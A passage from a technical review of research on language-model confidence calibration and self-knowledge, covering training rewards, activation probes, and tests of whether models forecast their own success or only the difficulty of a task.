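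DCPO's confidence reward can also favor overconfidence. The reward is −|q − t|, where q is the model's confidence and the target t is halfway between the outcome of the attempt and the success rate for the problem. Suppose the model solves a problem 75% of the time, and its confidence is the same whether or not an attempt succeeds. The target is 87.5% for a success and 37.5% for a failure, and the expected absolute error is lowest at a confidence of 87.5%. If the model can identify a wrong answer, the reward is highest at a confidence of 37.5%, when it should be zero. Ma and colleagues prove that separate training leads to calibrated confidence on average, but their proof assumes a proper scoring rule, and absolute error isn't one.

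### Agents on long tasks

On long tasks, a model can update its estimate of its chance of success at every step. To train the household-chores agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B, Hathidara rewarded confidence at each step for being close to the final outcome, measured by squared distance. AUROC is the best measure of whether the agent learned to distinguish successes from failures, beyond learning that its success rate is low.

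The agent states its first estimate after choosing an action but before seeing the result, so the estimate is almost an advance forecast. Training raised the AUROC of this estimate from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70, depending on which of four versions of the reward was used. A control agent, rewarded for task success and correct formatting but not for calibration, reached only 0.57. The untrained agent's first estimates were barely informative. In a separate check, when Hathidara had it always choose the most probable token, it stated exactly 50% on all 64 tasks.

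Over the first three steps, overall AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.74–0.79. But the agent did not clearly improve at telling successful from failed attempts at the same task, where AUROC went from 0.61 to 0.59–0.66. It learned to recognize sooner which tasks it usually fails. Its success rate stayed at about 20%.

A 14-billion-parameter agent's AUROC over all steps rose from 0.697 to 0.729. The 95% interval for this increase runs from −0.016 to 0.073, so training may have had no effect. The same reward raised the 7-billion-parameter agent's AUROC by 0.058, with an interval from 0.014 to 0.103.

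The length of an attempt also affects AUROC over all steps, because failed attempts run longer. On the untrained 14-billion-parameter agent's attempts, a rule that uses only the step number and scores later steps lower has an AUROC of 0.755, which is higher than the AUROC of the trained agent's confidence.

### Clustering on a few values

Trained models may still use very few confidence values. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* measures this with the effective number of values,

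effective number = 1 / Σᵥ pᵥ²

where pᵥ is the share of responses that state value v. A model that uses four values equally often scores 4, and one that states 95% in nine responses out of ten and 60% in the rest scores 1.2. Models trained with GRPO, the combined reward and DCPO all scored below 10. Right and wrong answers then often share the same confidence, which limits AUROC.

Earlier papers report less clustering in confidence scores. Damani and colleagues found that their model used the whole range of confidence on HotpotQA, and Ma and colleagues describe DCPO's confidence as balanced and continuous. The amount of clustering may depend on the task.

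One reason for clustering is that the model writes its confidence as text, with digits chosen partly at random. If the right value is 70% and the model states 60% half the time and 80% the other half, its average is right, but its expected squared error is 0.01 higher than if it always stated 70%. Training therefore pushes it toward a single number for each response. That number could differ from response to response, but the model already produces a few numbers most often before training, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen numbers that the model produces.

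*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* proposes to stop using written numbers. Its method, CREDO, reserves two tokens, H and L, and calculates confidence after the answer as

confidence = P(H) / (P(H) + P(L))

CREDO's confidence comes from a trained output, as P(IK) did. It can take any value between 0 and 1, and ordinary gradient descent can adjust it directly. On both maths and code, CREDO had better accuracy and calibration than methods in which the model writes its confidence as a number. Users of a closed model could see a confidence like CREDO's only if the company chose to display it.

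The trained model's confidence was often inconsistent across answers to the same question. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to an unfamiliar question, the model's confidence in answers that could not both be correct often added up to more than 100%, though the excess was smaller than after training that rewarded only correctness.

### Whether larger models gain more

The best evidence that larger models gain more from this training comes from CALIBER's results for confidence given after answering, on subjects the models weren't trained on. During reinforcement learning, AUROC on GPQA rose from 0.626 to 0.731 in the 30-billion-parameter model but stayed at 0.58 in the smaller one. On TriviaQA, it rose by 0.26 in the larger model and 0.05 in the smaller. The gains were similar on maths, which both models were trained on, at 0.19 for the larger model and 0.16 for the smaller.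 The larger model may be better at using what it knows about unfamiliar subjects to judge its answers, but the models' different architectures and training schedules could also explain the results.

Within the Qwen3 family, the larger model was not better calibrated. When Ma and colleagues repeated their maths experiment with Qwen3-14B, DCPO's average ECE was 0.135, against 0.128 for Qwen3-8B, although the larger model solved more problems. With the combined reward, ECE was 0.140 for the 14B model and 0.139 for the 8B model. They report no AUROC for the larger model, so it may have improved at separating right answers from wrong ones. Model family mattered more than size. After DCPO, Llama 3.1 8B solved only 14% of the problems and had an ECE of 0.31.

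For advance forecasts, the evidence instead favors smaller models. CALIBER's smaller model made the more informative forecasts, and when Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models to forecast their own success, the small models improved the most.

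## Whether models predict their own ability or the difficulty of the task

Almost any language model could correctly forecast a 99% chance of adding two small numbers and a 1% chance of proving a famous conjecture. These forecasts require some knowledge of mathematics but no knowledge of the particular model. On a benchmark of mixed difficulty, a model can therefore get a high AUROC just by knowing which tasks are hard. Kadavath and colleagues raised this concern about P(IK), a model's predicted probability that it knows the answer. A model trained to predict P(IK) might instead learn how hard questions are in general.

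A larger model knows more about programming, mathematics and the world, so it should be better at judging which tasks are hard for anyone. Its forecasts of its own success could therefore improve with scale without any gain in self-knowledge. A user with only one model may not care where a good forecast comes from. But a forecast based only on general difficulty can't help someone choose between two equally capable models, because it would be the same for both. It also misses any weakness that other models don't share.

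### A test with two models

Suppose models X and Y each solve 70 out of 100 tasks. Both solve the same 60, both fail the same 20, and each solves a different ten of the remaining 20. A difficulty score forecasts a 100% chance of success on the tasks both solve, 0% on those both fail, and 50% on the other 20. This forecast is perfectly calibrated for each model, although it contains nothing specific to either one.

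| Forecast of X's success | AUROC, all 100 tasks | AUROC, the 20 tasks where X and Y differ |
|---|---|---|
| X's own forecast, with perfect self-knowledge | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Difficulty score | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Y's perfect forecast of its own success, reused for X | 0.76 | 0.00 |

Perfect self-knowledge outperforms the difficulty score by only 0.02 across all the tasks, but by 0.50 on the 20 tasks where the models differ.

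The last row shows why the test needs a difficulty score as well as a second model. On the tasks where they differ, Y succeeds exactly when X fails, so Y's confidence is generally higher on the tasks X fails. If X had no self-knowledge and scored 0.50 on these tasks, it would still beat Y's reused forecast by a wide margin. Beating another model's forecast is therefore evidence of self-knowledge only if X's forecast also beats the difficulty score.

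### Two models with different pretraining data

Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture and roughly equal ability. Model A was pretrained on four repetitions of a high-quality dataset, and Model B on one copy mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. After training each model to forecast its own success on trivia, they looked at the test questions that only one model answered correctly.

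| | Questions only A got right (650) | Questions only B got right (826) |
|---|---|---|
| A's average P(IK) | 46.3% | 40.8% |
| B's average P(IK) | 40.9% | 47.7% |

Each model gave higher forecasts for the questions only it could answer. General difficulty can't explain this, because it would make both models more confident about the same group of questions. But the differences were only 5 to 7 percentage points, and both models' average forecasts were below 50% even on the questions they got right.

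The researchers then trained each model to predict model A's success and, separately, model B's. If a model has useful information about itself, it should learn to predict its own results better than the other model can.

| Model making the forecast | AUROC for A's success | AUROC for B's success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8633 | 0.8460 |
| B | 0.8631 | 0.8717 |

B predicted its own success better than A could, but A had no advantage in predicting itself. B may simply be the better forecaster. Suppose B's general superiority adds b to its AUROC whichever model it is predicting, and self-knowledge adds s when a model predicts itself. Then

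s − b = 0.8633 − 0.8631 = 0.0002

s + b = 0.8717 − 0.8460 = 0.0257

so s and b are both about 0.013. By this estimate, self-knowledge contributed very little. Even without it, A predicted B's success with an AUROC of 0.846. The researchers got similar results when they used only the questions on which the models differed.

### Later comparisons between models

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, repeated the exchange with much larger models. They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict from an exam question alone whether Llama would answer it correctly. Llama's predictions about itself were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's predictions about Llama were right 78.2% of the time, so Llama had no advantage. The test is weak, however, because Llama answered 78.3% of the questions correctly, and always predicting success would have done just as well.

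When the predictors could also see the answer, Qwen predicted whether both models' answers were correct better than Llama did, probably because it could answer more of the questions correctly. A Qwen3-8B model trained on the results of eight models predicted whether Llama 3.1 8B's answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.890, against 0.857 for one trained on Llama's results alone. Both results concern answers already given, but they suggest that many of the same questions are hard for different models.

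In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) examined questions on which models differ. They recorded the activations of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, at the end of each question, before the model answered. They trained linear probes to predict one model's success from its own activations or from another model's.

Over all questions, another model's activations usually predicted whether a model would answer correctly about as well as the model's own. The models had the same outcome on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems. On the factual questions where they differed, a model's own activations predicted its success better in all nine comparisons. In maths, they had no advantage. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that models differ in which facts they can recall, whereas the difficulty of a maths problem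 depends on its structure.

The factual advantage was small and did not grow with size. In a follow-up that added Qwen3-32B, the average advantage in AUROC across the network's layers was 0.015 to 0.034 for the three smaller models, depending on the dataset, and 0 to 0.022 for Qwen3-32B.

Even these figures may overstate self-knowledge. Ashuach and colleagues also report each advantage as a share of the gap between the other model's AUROC and 1, so the AUROCs themselves can be calculated. For Qwen3-32B on TriviaQA, the average AUROC was about 0.48 using its own activations and 0.46 using another model's. The advantage was statistically significant, but neither score was better than chance. As with Y's reused forecast, predictions from the other model's activations may have been inversely related to actual success. At the best layer, a model's own activations did somewhat better on TriviaQA,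 with AUROCs of about 0.53 to 0.61 across the four models.

Moran and Whiting similarly compared models' stated forecasts and found that two models' confidence did not significantly predict which of them would do better, except when only one was a reasoning model.

### Reading likely success from activations

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared their activation-based scores with a predictor that used only the question's text. A separate OpenAI model converted each question into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The predictor used these numbers and each language model's record on trivia to learn which questions that model tended to answer correctly. The researchers tested both methods on new trivia and on other subjects. In each table cell, the first number is the AUROC from the text alone and the second is the AUROC from the model's activations.

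| Model | Trivia | Birth years | Countries of cities | Olympic medals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.807 / 0.758 | 0.723 / 0.800 | 0.708 / 0.842 | 0.622 / 0.586 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.846 / 0.796 | 0.673 / 0.760 | 0.710 / 0.880 | 0.638 / 0.645 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.852 / 0.804 | 0.630 / 0.722 | 0.663 / 0.732 | 0.623 / 0.680 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.789 / 0.734 | 0.623 / 0.680 | 0.682 / 0.840 | 0.626 / 0.670 |
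| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 0.790 / 0.735 | 0.709 / 0.825 | 0.663 / 0.879 | 0.601 / 0.638 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.759 / 0.826 | 0.583 / 0.708 | 0.672 / 0.880 | 0.568 / 0.770 |

On new trivia questions, the text alone predicted success better than the activations did for every model except Llama 3.3 70B. On the other factual subjects, the activations did better in 17 of 18 comparisons. Neither method transferred well to grade-school maths, where the activations' AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.60.

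The largest model had the highest activation-based AUROC on trivia and medals and tied for the highest on cities, but it came second to last on birth years. Its clear lead on medals is the best sign in these results that size has an effect.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the activations contain a signal of the model's own competence. The comparison shows that the activations contain information the text predictor lacks, but that information could still be about how hard a question is for models in general. For Mistral 7B, the correct answers with the highest scores were the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, which most models would know. The researchers could have tested for general difficulty by using one model's activations to predict another's success, but did not.

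### Predicting behavior instead of success

The best-known evidence that models have special access to information about themselves concerns their behavior. Binder, Chua and colleagues (*Looking Inward*, 2024) asked models to predict, for example, whether their reply to a given prompt would be an even number, or what its second character would be. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The researchers trained each model on about 30,000 examples of its own behavior, trained a second model on the same examples, and tested both on new kinds of prompt.

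Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behavior correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. Since each model predicted itself better than the other model did, a difference in general ability can't explain both results. More training examples did not close the gap. When the researchers trained GPT-4o further to change its behavior, its predictions matched the new behavior more often than the old (35.4% against 21.7%), although they had not trained it on any predictions about the new behavior.

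Binder and colleagues suggest that the model internally works out what it would reply, then uses that to predict a property of the reply. This would not be enough to predict success, which also depends on facts about the world that the model may have wrong. For example, a model that would answer "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia can correctly predict that the second letter of its reply will be "y" and still be certain that the reply is right. Working out the reply can help only indirectly, such as when the model finds several answers about equally likely and treats this as a sign that it may fail.

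The advantage also disappeared on some questions about behavior. Llama was 74.5% accurate at predicting whether a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would sway its answer, but GPT-4o was 76.5% accurate at predicting this about Llama. Models also failed to predict properties of long replies, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. If models work out the reply internally, they may work out only the first few words, which would be little help in forecasting success on a long software task.

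Other researchers question whether the advantage is introspection. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) argues that a model may predict itself better than another model does because the two differ in their training data or built-in tendencies. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models predict themselves better and attributes this to each model's access to its own learned concepts, but argues that such self-prediction experiments do not show that models are aware of their own processing.

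Two studies reached different conclusions about whether models have special access to information about their own behavior. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's explanation of its answer helped other models predict its behavior more than an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models read summaries of their own past behavior and predicted how they would behave on new tests. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.19 with their actual behavior, while an outside model, Claude Sonnet 4, achieved 0.28 from the same summaries. When given summaries of another model's behavior, models predicted that model at least as well as they predicted themselves.

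### Knowing whether it will be right and knowing what it will say

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, used two games to separate a model's ability to predict its own success from its ability to judge a question's difficulty. In the Delegate Game, a model tries to maximize its team's score by either answering each question or passing it to a teammate whose earlier results it has seen. The choice serves as a forecast of whether the model would answer correctly. Ackerman correlated it with whether the model had answered the same question correctly in a separate test, controlling for features such as the question's topic, its length and how hard people rated it. For some models, the analysis also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

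Many of the 17 models showed some ability beyond these cues, and newer models tended to do better. But the highest correlation was only 0.3, and the cues often predicted the models' choices at least as well as the models' past success did. Some cues misled the models. For example, several were more likely to pass on factual questions with numerical answers, although they did better than average on those. Ackerman controlled for how hard questions are for people, but not for how hard they are for other language models. The newer models may therefore have become better at recognizing what is hard for models in general.

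The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can predict its own answer. The experimenter shows the model a multiple-choice question from the earlier test, tells it that its previous answer was wrong without showing that answer, and asks for a different one. To comply reliably, the model has to work out what it would have said. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the same games posted to the forum LessWrong, found that even the best models changed their answers only about a quarter as often as they should have, after allowing for changes caused by the new prompt. In the later paper, the best models changed their answers about half as often as they should have.

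In the forum report, GPT-4.1 showed the strongest evidence of predicting its own answers but was worse than GPT-4o at deciding which questions to delegate.

### Size, reasoning and two kinds of difficulty

Difficulty for people and difficulty for a particular model can also diverge as models improve. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* examined activations from 60 models before they answered. Probes recovered the human difficulty of competition maths problems with a rank correlation of 0.82 in the smaller models and up to 0.89 in the larger ones. The researchers fitted the trend with

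1 − ρ = C × N^(−α)

where ρ is the rank correlation, N is the number of parameters and C is a constant. With their estimate of α = 0.045, a model ten times larger comes about 10% closer to a perfect correlation. For school maths problems rated by how often language models solved them, α was 0.020, or about 5% closer, and the highest correlation was only 0.58. The two sets contain different problems, so the comparison is not clean, but it suggests that larger models become better at recognizing what people find hard more than what models find hard.

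Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* by using the same competition problems for both kinds of difficulty. They tested OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of reasoning effort, again reading its activations before it began to reason.

| Reasoning effort | Correlation with human difficulty | Correlation with the model's own success rate |
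|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Medium | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| High | 0.83 | 0.40 |

As the model reasoned for longer, the probes became worse at predicting its success but hardly changed at predicting human difficulty ratings. They still predicted the model's success better than the human ratings did at every level of reasoning, so the activations contained information beyond what people find hard. That information may be about what is hard for language models in general. Lugoloobi and colleagues did not test this by trying to predict one model's success from another's activations.

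Part of the decline may be due to measurement. The researchers estimated GPT-OSS-20B's success rate from only five attempts per problem, and more reasoning leaves fewer failures to predict. On a separate group of maths tests, the AUROC of a linear probe fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.64 at high effort, while the model's success rate rose from 87% to 92%. A more flexible probe reached 0.76 at high effort, so much of the information was still present in a form that a linear probe could not extract.

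Reasoning may also produce new information about a particular attempt. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examined activations early in the reasoning, before the model had settled on an answer. Once the analysis accounted for each question's difficulty, the activations added little to predictions of which questions the model would get right, but they could still distinguish right from wrong attempts at the same question.

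These experiments varied reasoning effort or followed a single attempt. None compared a model's forecasts of its own success with another model's forecasts before and after reasoning training, so they don't show whether such training adds to a model's knowledge of itself.
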